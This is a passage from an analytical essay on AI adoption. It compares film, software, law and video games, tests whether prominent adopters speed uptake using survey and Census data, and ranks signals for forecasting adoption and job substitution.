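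In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Woods (2026) borrows the standing of famous artists to argue for AI as a creative tool. He cites Soderbergh, the musician Peter Gabriel and the director Harmony Korine, with whom he has made four films. A less established filmmaker could defend using AI in the same way. This is the clearest sign in film of the process that the prominent-adopter claim describes. It shows that people can use endorsements as arguments, but it doesn't show that endorsements change anyone's behaviour.

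Hollywood's tone on AI began to change before Scorsese spoke. In March 2026, Axios was already describing a shift from universal fear to curiosity. Spielberg had softened his remarks by then, and Affleck had sold his company, so Scorsese may have been following the change as much as leading it.

Concealment also continued after his announcement. At the end of June, Albergotti wrote in *Hollywood shouldn't fear AI* (2026) that studios were using AI to cut the cost of effects, though executives might not like to say so out loud. In September Bennion would not name the film he had been asked to help, because he was "sworn to secrecy", and he complained that the industry was full of hypocrites. Affleck's, Boyle's, DuVernay's and Fincher's films and the three titles named in the July 2026 shareholder letter make seven, about 2% of the 300 that Netflix counted. Other productions have surely disclosed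 their use, but for most of the 300 the public knows only that they exist. Because a company-wide total lets everyone involved stay anonymous, it may have revealed more AI use than all the directors' interviews combined.

Fincher's experience shows that disclosing the use of AI can draw criticism. In November 2026 critics saw *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, his Netflix film starring Brad Pitt, which credits a "generative consultant". Patrick Tomasso, a filmmaker with a large online following, said that he had left "completely gutted" by the AI in it, and complained that faces changed mid-scene. Fincher defended the technology in the Los Angeles Times the same week. "Well, it exists," he said. "Should we not use it?" Yee (2026), in *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI*, notes that some reviewers had also criticised the film's use of AI.

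Landymore (2026) reports in *David Fincher Considers Ending Career After Setting His Reputation on Fire* that the first reviews had been solid. The headline connects the outrage with Fincher's remark that this could be his last film, but Fincher attributed that to his age and changing priorities. Nobody has shown that he has lost work or viewers. Still, one of the most admired technicians in film, known for effects that nobody notices, was attacked for using AI openly. A director without his record might well conclude that it is safer to say nothing about using it. Jacopo Reale, who works for an AI production company in Rome, received death threats after his first AI-assisted film spread online.

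Some viewers complained about quality, such as garbled lines and odd physics, and might have accepted the same tools if the results had looked right. Fincher says he uses AI to fix things that nobody would ever notice. Viewers can object only to the AI they detect or hear about, and good work passes without comment, so the public reaction makes AI look less accepted than it is in practice. It also gives filmmakers a reason to hide their use of AI.

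### What audiences think

Several polls taken since the end of 2025 are fairly consistent about what audiences dislike. The National Research Group, which studies audiences for the film industry, published a survey with TheWrap in early 2026. In it, 56% of people said that AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7% said they already were. Almost three in five thought it unacceptable for a studio to release a film whose script AI had written from scratch. Yet when asked how AI would affect interest in various kinds of entertainment, respondents most often said it would make no difference.

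Gallup found harsher opinions later in the year, with 55% of Americans saying that creative work involving AI is worse than work made only by people. People who hold this opinion can still watch a film made with AI. Respondents may also have different kinds of AI work in mind when they answer. Angelo suspects that most of the AI content people come across is low-quality video on social media, which would make their answers more negative regardless of what they might think of a well-made battle scene.

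In November 2026 the National Research Group studied the views of Generation Z, people born from about 1997 to 2012, for Cheng's *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (2026). Nearly two-thirds found it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про. But 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than in the previous two generations, and they were more willing to accept AI in colour correction and special effects. Cheng opens with a 22-year-old who spotted an AI-made animated sequence in Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* and found it off-putting.

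These polls asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether opinion moved after any of the endorsements. Measuring that would take a poll that asked the same question before and after. The polls do suggest that a majority still objected to the most visible uses of AI after more than a year of famous directors supporting it. They also suggest why the studios have met so little resistance, since Netflix uses AI mostly in effects and other post-production work, where audiences mind it least. Scorsese's storyboards never reach the screen, so his example gives viewers no reason to change their minds about AI actors or scripts.

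Young people's opinions matter most for a forecast, because they will be the main audience for years. In a 2026 survey by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 44.2% of children aged 10 to 13 found AI fascinating, while 27.4% of 19-year-olds chose the word "doom", according to Stevenson (2026), in *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?*. Cobb (2026), in *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha*, describes the pattern as opinions souring with age. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so the younger children might keep their enthusiasm as they grow up. Audiences would then become friendlier to AI even without directors' influence, but this won't happen if children become warier in their late teens.

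Ticket sales would be better evidence than any of these answers. China's first fully AI-made film in cinemas did badly at the box office, according to a headline on Landymore's site, Futurism. An American counterpart, the science-fiction film *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, was due to open on 4 December 2026. A film's takings depend on its story, marketing and number of screens, so one failure would not prove that audiences reject AI. A hit would show that people will pay to see one such film, as *Avatar* did for 3D.

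## Software, law and video games compared

In film, the use of AI was already well under way when the best-known endorsement came. Software, law and video games can show whether this is usual, because respected people took up AI at different times in each industry and different people judge the work. If prominent adopters speed up the spread of AI, it should have spread fastest in the industries where they appeared earliest or in the greatest numbers.

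### Software

Most programmers were using AI before the most respected among them endorsed it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys its users every year. The share who said they used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and nearly 80% in 2025. People choose whether to answer, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts, but that can't explain so large a rise.

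Several well-known programmers converted to AI coding tools in the winter after the 2025 survey. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for letting AI write a program without paying much attention to the code. In January 2026 he wrote that he had gone within weeks from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to AI agents, which plan and carry out work in many steps. The same month Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said that AI had written part of one of his hobby projects, and Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, urged sceptical colleagues to try AI tools.

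David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, said in summer 2025 that he preferred to type his own code. In January 2026 he praised AI agents. By Briscoe and Safford's reasoning, his change of mind is the most informative of these because he had been reluctant. But nearly four in five respondents to Stack Overflow's survey were using AI by then, so neither he nor the others can have started the spread of AI tools in general.

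These programmers might have helped to spread agents, which were still fairly new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the share of projects showing signs of agent activity on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, has more than doubled since late 2025. The dates fit the prominent-adopter claim better here than in film, but they fit an improvement in the tools just as well, since new models came out in late 2025 and Karpathy said that the models had crossed a threshold. A forecaster who heard these programmers change their minds would have been right to expect faster uptake of agents, whether or not anyone copied them.

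The most striking usage figure comes from a vendor, Anthropic, whose October 2026 filing for its stock market listing says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the figure in its headline. Anthropic employs some of the world's keenest AI users and pays far less than the market price for AI, so its figure is weak evidence of how much a bank's software department uses it. The Decoder (2026) reported earlier internal data showing the company's engineers shipping eight times as much code, but judged the real productivity gain unclear.

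AI's share of code also differs from uptake, which is the share of engineers who use AI. If one engineer in a team of ten uses an agent to write 81 files a week, and the other nine write one file each by hand, AI writes 90% of the team's code but uptake is 10%. Uptake can also be higher than AI's share of the code, if everyone uses AI for short suggestions and types the rest.

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, according to The Information. Anthropic reported passing that share in its own code in 2026. Amodei's early, public confidence predicted the direction of change better than its timing, and Anthropic was among the companies where his forecast was most likely to come true.

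### Law

Law had a prominent adopter much earlier. In February 2023 Allen & Overy, one of London's most prestigious firms, announced that it was giving about 3,500 lawyers access to Harvey, an AI tool for legal work built on OpenAI's models. Its lawyers had been testing the tool since November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The accounting firm PwC adopted Harvey for its legal staff in March 2023, and by February 2025 Harvey had 235 customers, including most of the ten largest American law firms.

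This looks like the pattern the prominent-adopter claim describes, at least among large firms, but a customer list doesn't show how often lawyers use the tool. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, 11% of lawyers used AI in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The tool they mentioned most often in 2024 was ChatGPT, which any lawyer could try without knowing what Allen & Overy had bought. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis also added AI to their research databases during 2023. Many lawyers already used these databases, so they had little need of a famous firm's example to try AI.

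In the survey, 46% of lawyers at firms with at least 100 lawyers used AI in 2024, compared with 18% of those who practised alone. Allen & Overy's announcement may have mattered most to the large firms that compete with it for clients and recruits. But those firms also had technology staff, training budgets and salespeople calling on them, so they would probably have adopted AI sooner than small firms even without the announcement.

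Clients and courts can react badly to errors in a lawyer's work. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The case became widely known among lawyers, so in the first year after Allen & Overy's announcement the profession had both a celebrated example of AI use and a notorious one, and uptake still rose. Hourly billing may have had more effect on some firms than either example, because a firm that charges by the hour loses income when a task takes half the time, unless it raises its rates or wins more work.

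### Video games

Game studios known for using AI have mostly become known for it through criticism. Players spotted odd details in the artwork of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, including a Santa with what looked like six fingers, and in February 2025 its publisher, Activision, acknowledged on the game's store page that it had used generative AI. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, one of the most admired games of the year, because its developers had used AI-generated images during production.

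The clearest test of a prominent adopter's influence came the same month, when Swen Vincke, who runs Larian, the studio behind the much-praised *Baldur's Gate 3*, said his staff used generative AI to explore ideas. Fans and some artists were angry, although he said no AI-generated material would appear in the studio's next game. Because of the reaction, he announced in January 2026 that Larian would not use the tools for concept art at all.

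Even so, the number of games that disclose AI has risen quickly. Since January 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has required developers to say whether they used generative AI. Totally Human Media, a firm that analyses the games market, counted about 1,000 games on Steam that disclosed using it in 2024 and 7,818 in July 2025, or 7% of everything on sale. About one in five games released in 2025 disclosed using it.

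These figures count disclosures of AI use, though Valve requires developers to disclose it, and few of them can have been following a celebrity. Some of the early growth came from older games whose developers filled in the new form late. Most games on Steam come from small teams, which may use AI images because they can't afford an illustrator. In January 2026 Valve told developers that the form covers material players see or hear, and that they need not report tools that only make their work more efficient. A drop in the count after that date would therefore not be evidence of lower uptake.

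Developers' own answers show much less growth. In the annual survey by the Game Developers Conference, the industry's main professional gathering, 31% said in 2024 that they personally used generative AI, and 36% said so in both 2025 and 2026. From 2024 to 2026, the share who thought it was having a negative effect on the industry rose from 18% to 52%. Use did not fall as disapproval rose, so stigma probably affects private use less than the prominent-adopter claim implies, though it may have stopped use from growing further.

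Players, like film audiences, complain about AI more than they stay away. *Arc Raiders* drew criticism because its makers used AI to generate some of its voices, but it had sold more than 12 million copies by January 2026.

| Industry | Prominent adopters | Who judges the work | Share of individuals using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Several famous programmers, mostly January 2026 | Automated tests, then colleagues and users | 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024, nearly 80% in 2025 (Stack Overflow) |
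| Law | Allen & Overy, February 2023 | Clients and courts | 11% in 2023, 30% in 2024 (American Bar Association) |
| Video games | Few; Larian, criticised in December 2025 | Players | 31% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 2026 (Game Developers Conference) |

Law had the earliest prominent adopter, but in 2024 lawyers were half as likely as programmers to use AI. Game developers, who had hardly any respected advocates, used it at about the same rate as lawyers. The three surveys used different questions and volunteer respondents, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful, but the gap between software and the other two is too wide to dismiss. Programmers also started earlier, because GitHub released its coding assistant, Copilot, for general sale in June 2022.

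### Where the Census Bureau places them

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The sector figures in the table come from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except the one for professional services, which comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* by the Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026).

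| Sector | Firms using AI | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | May 2026 | Software and game publishers, film, data hosting |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 | Banks and insurers |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | About 33% | End of 2025 | Law firms, accountants, engineers, computer services firms |
| Retail | About 14% | May 2026 | Shops |
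| All firms | 19.8% | May 2026 | |

The survey puts software publishers in the Information sector with game publishers and film studios, but it puts firms that write software for clients in professional services with lawyers. Allen notes that the data can't separate the parts of professional services. The survey therefore can't rank software against games or law, though all three fall in the sectors that use AI most.

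Sector figures also vary by chance. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 45% for the Information sector in late March 2026, and the figure for early May was 39.7%. AI use is unlikely to have fallen that fast. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, puts the standard error of a sector's figure at one to three percentage points, and the Census Bureau found no significant change in the sector over those months.

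Large firms use AI more than small ones do. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. The lowest figure was 21.1%, for firms with five to nine employees, and the figure for firms with one to four was 23.3%. Sectors differ more among the largest firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026, which about 117,000 businesses answered. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60% used AI. Only about one in ten businesses that received the questions answered them, so firms with something to report may be overrepresented.

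The Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025, so these figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about any business function, including marketing and accounts. According to Goldschlag, the national figure was 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, in the series published by Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Half of the 14.6-point rise between September 2025 and October 2026 came when the question changed.

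Allen found that the new survey question raised reported AI use by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, an increase of about half, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%. A factory that used AI only to write its advertisements would have answered no to the old question but yes to the new one. A law firm produces documents, so much of its AI use may have counted under the old question too.

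In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence", after an executive order required federal agencies to use that name for AI. The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, which suggests that businesses understood the question.

Under the old wording, the high-use sectors were ahead from the start. In the autumn of 2023, 13.8% of businesses in the Information sector and 9.1% in professional services used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 3.9% of all businesses, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). Allen's figures imply that professional services had reached about 22.5% by September 2025, roughly two and a half times as much, and the national figure grew by about the same multiple. Law's sector kept its relative lead but didn't extend it in the two years when Harvey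 was signing up a series of famous firms. Any strong influence those firms had on others was too narrow to show in a sector that also contains accountants, engineers and consultants.

Other surveys give higher numbers because they count different things. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, including coding. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That series comes from Ramp, which sells payment cards to businesses and whose customers are probably more open to new software than the average shop or builder. Both figures are compatible with a quarter of firms using AI, since most firms are small and most workers work for larger ones.

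Few businesses so far say that AI has changed their staff numbers. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 2.3% of firms told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had increased their employment over the past six months, 2.0% that AI had reduced it, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. Information was the only sector where more than 8% reported a change. That sector includes software, games and film, so the few reductions that firms attribute to AI may be concentrated there, but firms in the sector may also have hired because of AI.

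### Other explanations for the differences

Programmers may have moved first because a computer can check much of their work. An agent can find out within seconds, and at almost no cost, that a program doesn't run or fails its tests, and it can try again until the program passes. A computer can't test a legal argument this way, though a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. Game development includes both work that a computer can check and work that it can't. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 47% of those who used generative AI used it to help with code and 19% to generate artwork or other assets, though developers also risk more backlash from players if they use it for art.

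Checkability does not explain why firms in general start using AI. No automatic test can judge a marketing plan, yet among the businesses using AI that Bonney and colleagues studied, 52% used it for sales and marketing and 45% for strategy, compared with 41% for information technology. Checkability may matter more for how much work people hand over once they have started. An engineer with good tests can leave an agent working for hours, while someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email still reads the result. Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

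The tasks a job involves may matter more than either fame or testing. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024, of whom 12% used generative AI for work. Workers were more likely to use it if AI could speed up more of their occupation's tasks. This link was stronger for people with degrees, those whose work involved abstract reasoning, and those with a say in workplace decisions. Programmers and lawyers both fit this description, which would put their industries ahead even without famous early adopters. In the UK, the Office for National Statistics similarly reports that 58% of businesses in information and communication use AI, compared with 13% in construction.

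Firm size explains part of the pattern in law, partly because a larger firm is more likely to have at least one employee who uses AI. If one employee in 20 used AI and firms counted any use at all, about 19% of four-person firms and almost every 250-person firm would report using it. Henseke found that occupations with more to gain from AI were no quicker to turn that potential into use in larger workplaces. Size also does not explain why software leads. Yu and colleagues looked only at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and had an AI model rate each company's AI use from its annual report. In 2025, 62% of the technology companies had AI in full-scale use or deeper, compared with 21% of all the companies. However, many of those technology companies sell AI, so their annual reports describe their products as well as their own use of AI.

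Employers can raise uptake directly by buying tools, training people and telling them they may use AI. Henseke reviews Danish research in which employers' encouragement substantially raised use and restrictions were a leading barrier for non-users. He also cites Bick and colleagues, who found that encouragement was the main predictor of the gap in use between the United States and Europe. Henseke's own results give more weight to workers' skills and the content of their jobs. Both findings could be right if employers mainly encourage people whose jobs suit AI.

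Allen & Overy encouraged its own lawyers to use the tool by buying it for thousands of them, which could raise their use a great deal even if nobody outside the firm paid attention. A famous programmer who praises an agent doesn't provide it to anyone. If employer encouragement is the stronger force, the number of licences is the most useful part of an announcement like Allen & Overy's, and a forecaster could use the same figure for a little-known firm.

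Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $10 would cost about 77 cents a year later. All three industries could buy at these prices, so the fall can help explain why uptake rose in all of them, but it can't by itself explain why software was ahead of law.

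Price probably matters more in some of these industries than in others. If a lawyer bills $500 an hour and a tool costs $200 a month, the tool pays for itself by saving 24 minutes of billable time a month. If its price fell 13-fold, two minutes would be enough, but few lawyers who had turned it down at 24 minutes would change their minds. For a two-person game studio with no money for an illustrator, or a company that runs coding agents day and night, a fall of that size could easily decide whether they use AI. This would fit the quick rise in AI disclosures on Steam and the growth of agents since late 2025.

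Copyright held back AI in games more visibly than in software or law. In 2023 Valve was rejecting some games with AI-generated artwork because their developers could not show that they held the rights to it. In January 2024 it began allowing most such games, provided that developers disclosed the AI material, and the number of games with these disclosures then rose. GitHub Copilot drew a lawsuit over its use of public code in November 2022, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, promised in September 2023 to defend customers sued over Copilot's output. Law firms sell advice and drafting and seldom depend on owning the copyright in a contract, whereas game studios sell the images themselves, and American copyright law doesn't protect material that a machine made without enough human authorship.

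In the stigma model, Valve's rule change lowered the ordinary barriers to using AI but not the stigma, since players could use the new label to avoid games made with AI. Disclosed AI use rose about eightfold in roughly a year. No endorsement in any of the three industries was followed so closely by a change of that size, though the rule also created the record that shows the rise.

Three industries can suggest a pattern but not prove one. They can be ranked in only six orders, so a ranking by prominent adopters would match a ranking by uptake one time in six by chance. Here, the ranking by date of the first prominent adopter doesn't match, because law came first and software had the higher uptake. With so few cases, this is weak evidence against the claim, just as a match would have been weak evidence for it. Checkable work, job content, employer encouragement and a head start all favour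 software, and three cases are too few to separate their effects. That would take dozens of industries, or a comparison of similar firms in one industry where only some firms had a prominent adopter nearby.

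## Signals that forecast uptake and signals that forecast replaced work

The dates of the first prominent adopters did not predict which of software, law and games would adopt AI fastest. Other signals might predict this better if they appear far more often in industries that go on to adopt AI fast than in those that don't.

### How far one signal should move a forecast

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks an industry has a 30% chance of adopting AI fast, and that a famous person endorses AI early in 80% of fast industries and 60% of slow ones. Of 1,000 such industries, 300 would be fast, and 240 of those would have an endorsement. The other 700 would be slow, and 420 of those would have one too. Fast industries make up 240 of the 660 with an endorsement, so an endorsement should raise the forecast from 30% to 36%.

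Now suppose the forecaster learns that most firms in the industry have renewed a paid AI contract, which happens early in 60% of fast industries and 10% of slow ones. Out of 300 fast industries and 700 slow ones, that is 180 fast and 70 slow, so the forecast that this industry is fast should rise to 72%.

| Invented signal | Fast industries with it | Slow industries with it | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
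|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous endorsement | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| Most firms renew paid contracts | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

With these numbers, an endorsement should move the forecast by six points and the lack of one by 12. Most industries have a famous supporter of AI, so not having one is more surprising.

Six independent endorsements would raise the forecast to 71%, about as much as one wave of renewals would. But endorsements of AI are rarely independent. A better model can prompt several people to endorse AI at the same time, as may have happened with the programmers who changed their minds in January 2026, and several of the directors who back AI have a financial interest in it. Each additional endorsement therefore raises the forecast by much less than the one before.

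The percentages have to come from past cases, which are few. If the 10% for slow industries came from one industry in ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. The renewals would then raise the forecast only to 36%, the same as the endorsement does.

### Signals of uptake, from most to least useful

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), arranges public data on AI in the order economists expect a major technology to take effect. Tools get better and cheaper, then firms invest and adopt, and then productivity and jobs change, so measures of what AI can do move earliest. The research group METR, for example, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured in hours of a human expert's time, and that length has been doubling every several months. But METR's tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, so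 forecasters can't use them to predict whether lawyers will adopt AI before architects. METR's estimates also leave out the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems, which Soto and colleagues say nobody can observe directly.

The table ranks signals that a forecaster can follow within one industry. Stated plans are the only signal that published work has compared with later use, so the order of the others is a judgement. Among those, signals rank higher if they cost somebody money and would look different in an industry where AI spreads slowly.

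| Signal | Where the data are | How early it moves | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' stated plans | Census Bureau survey, every two weeks, by sector | About six months ahead | Many firms don't know their plans |
| Paid spending | Business card payments, AI companies' revenue | Before most staff use the tool | Licences can sit idle, and prices fall |
| Repeat use | Surveys of workers, software logs | After the first trials | Some employers demand visible use |
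| Employer policy | Published guidelines, staff surveys | Months before wide use | Bans hide use, and mandates inflate it |
| Contract and insurance terms | Union agreements, platform rules, policy wording | Before use, where rights or liability block it | Terms often follow practice |
| Adoption by former opponents or mid-ranking firms | Trade press, checked against a list made in advance | Before the most eminent firms, in some fields | A large industry always has a convert |

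The Census Bureau's survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the plans firms stated from 2023 onwards with the use they reported six months later. Uptake rose more slowly than planned at first, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the planned rate. On average, the plans came within two percentage points of actual use, according to *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, where both researchers work.

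An error of two points is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but large compared with the change a forecaster wants to predict, which has recently been three to five points in six months. A fairer test is whether firms' plans are more accurate than a forecast of no change. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. From a base of just under 4%, the plans were about half a point too high, and a forecast of no change would have been about half a point too low.

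Firms' plans predicted adoption much better later. In the last quarter of 2025, about 18% of firms used AI and just over 20% expected to be using it within six months. Six months later, just over 21% were. The plans missed by about one percentage point, and a forecast of no change would have missed by about three. Plans can also predict a change in the pace of adoption, which is harder than extending a trend. Goldschlag found that answers to the six-month question correctly predicted the change in early 2025.

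By the end of November 2026, 25.0% of American establishments used AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an account of a Goldman Sachs tracker. Firms now expect 28.2% within another six months. If they underestimate by the same amount again, the figure will be 30.5%.

Plans are less reliable for ranking industries. Late in 2025, firms in manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected AI use to rise by five or six points, while those in finance and professional services, which were already well ahead, expected about three. But TechInformed reports that finance and professional services then grew faster than planned, so their lead probably shrank more slowly than the plans implied.

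*The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) examined data in which about 20% of firms did not know whether they would use AI in six months, and about 7% did not know whether they had used it in the past two weeks. If a quarter of the undecided firms adopted, uptake would end up five points above the share that said yes, which is more than the whole rise that firms now expect. The survey's wording also changed in November 2025, so nobody can check the plans that firms stated that summer against later answers to the same question.

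Spending comes next because buying AI costs a firm money, while answering a survey or giving an interview does not. Payment still doesn't show that staff use what the firm bought. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked the accounts of companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise to what their workers did with it. Their sample six months after purchase covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages, and the firms differed widely in how fast and how broadly they took it up. Two of the three researchers work only for OpenAI, which sells the product and holds the records.

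Price changes also make AI spending hard to interpret. If a firm's AI bill stays flat while the price per task halves, the firm is using AI for twice as many tasks. Soto and colleagues publish no series on what firms pay, because posted prices may not match large customers' contracts and better models may need fewer tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) per task. They track technology companies' spending on data centres, but that includes spending unrelated to AI and can't show which industries will use the capacity.

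Repeat use separates people who have tried AI from people who work with it. Allen reports a national survey from November 2025 in which 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job, 35.2% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day. A year earlier, about 31% used it for their job and about 9% used it daily. Daily users were thus about 29% of all users in both years, even though the share of workers using AI rose by almost ten points. The daily share would have fallen if most new users had only tried it once.

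Most use was still light. A survey of executives in the same month found that 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI did so in no more than three business functions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most useful measure for a particular profession, because it uses surveys of workers to estimate adoption rates by occupation and by task. Managers and professionals have the highest rates, especially in business, finance and computing.

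Research on encouragement and restrictions suggests that employer policy can raise or lower AI use by itself. Netflix issued its rules for productions well before it reported AI use in hundreds of titles. A forecaster can look at who pays for the tools, which ones staff may use and for what, and whether staff get training. Rules are a poor guide when they ban or require AI, because some employees use banned tools and some who are told to use AI pretend to. Allen adds that senior managers, who once had reason to play down AI use, may now feel pressure to report it as proof of efficiency.

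Contract terms matter most where rights or liability stop people from using a tool they would otherwise buy. For example, Valve's rule change for games came before the jump in disclosures. Insurance could work the same way for architects, doctors or lawyers, because an insurer that agrees to cover work done with AI is betting its own money that errors are rare enough to price. But insurers have little reason to write a clause about AI until their customers use it, so a new exclusion may show that use is already common. Many such terms are also private, so forecasters will often hear of them only from people in the trade.

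Adoption by a former opponent is the weakest signal in the table, though it is better than adoption by a famous enthusiast. The forecaster has to name the opponent before the conversion happens. Mid-ranking firms are easier to track because there are many of them, and a rise in adoption from 5% to 15% among fifty ordinary firms is stronger evidence than a single conversion. However, these firms' caution could reflect embarrassment as much as a poor product. A panel of well-connected people, like the Cyworld hubs, might be a better signal than either, but a forecaster would have to recruit one.

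Whichever signals they use, forecasters are safer following one series over time than comparing several, because the series measure different things. The Census survey found that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while the executives' survey found that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms using AI.

### Why uptake is not substitution

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of an industry's firms use AI, that they apply it to 25% of their tasks, and that half of those tasks then need no person. If the firms are of similar size, the share of the industry's work that goes is

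0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 5%.

If lower costs let the industry sell 3% more, it needs 0.95 × 1.03 = 97.9% of the labour it used before, so it loses about 2% of its jobs. If it sold 5.3% more, it would lose none.

Jobs can also change a lot while uptake stays the same. If the same firms extended AI from 25% of their tasks to 50%, the share of work replaced would double to 10%, and with 3% more output the industry would lose 7% of its jobs. Uptake would still be 40%, so a forecaster who tracked only uptake would miss the job losses.

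The estimate also depends on firm size. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed about 32% of workers. If the 40% of firms in the example employed 60% of the industry's workers, AI would replace 7.5% of the work and the job loss would be 4.7%.

In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Because productivity would grow faster than output, the firms would need about 0.6% fewer workers, and the executives expected to cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Nine in ten executives said AI had so far affected neither employment nor productivity, so both forecasts were guesses.

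Firms' reasons for adopting AI don't settle whether it will replace work. Highfill and Samuels also compared the motives of firms that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018 with what later happened in their industries. TechInformed reports that where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to growth showed no statistically significant fall. Those industries used more capital and bought fewer services, so some of the savings may have come from spending less on outside suppliers rather than on the firms' own staff. Productivity gains were clearest where firms had wanted to offer new goods or services. But the study covers an earlier generation of AI, and its industry data are coarse. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* presents 2024 Census figures showing that about one in four firms using AI had it replace tasks that workers used to do, and nearly all reported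 no change in employment.

AI can also replace work by letting firms grow without hiring. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey of German tax advisers, found that firms that regularly used AI expected to grow without a matching increase in labour. Such growth leaves fewer openings for trainees but does not appear in layoff counts, because nobody loses a job.

The invented 50% may be the number most likely to change. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) argues that earlier estimates assumed AI would take over single tasks and leave people to coordinate them. An agent can also do the coordinating. In the paper's example, agents close a company's monthly accounts at 80% of a human bookkeeper's quality, and one reviewer catches the errors of fifty agents. The company then has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining 20% of the work.

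The model gives each occupation a projected score by multiplying AI's capability at each task by the share of the workflow that an agent can complete and by the local rate of adoption. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it puts adoption at about 91% in 2030, almost at its assumed ceiling, yet the most exposed occupations highlighted, such as credit analysts, score only 0.43 to 0.47, below the high-risk threshold of 0.65. Even in this model, nearly complete uptake leaves more than half of the work in those occupations with people. However, the capability scores are out of date. One of them rests on a score of about 75% on a mathematics test, and today's models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

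### Signs that AI is replacing work

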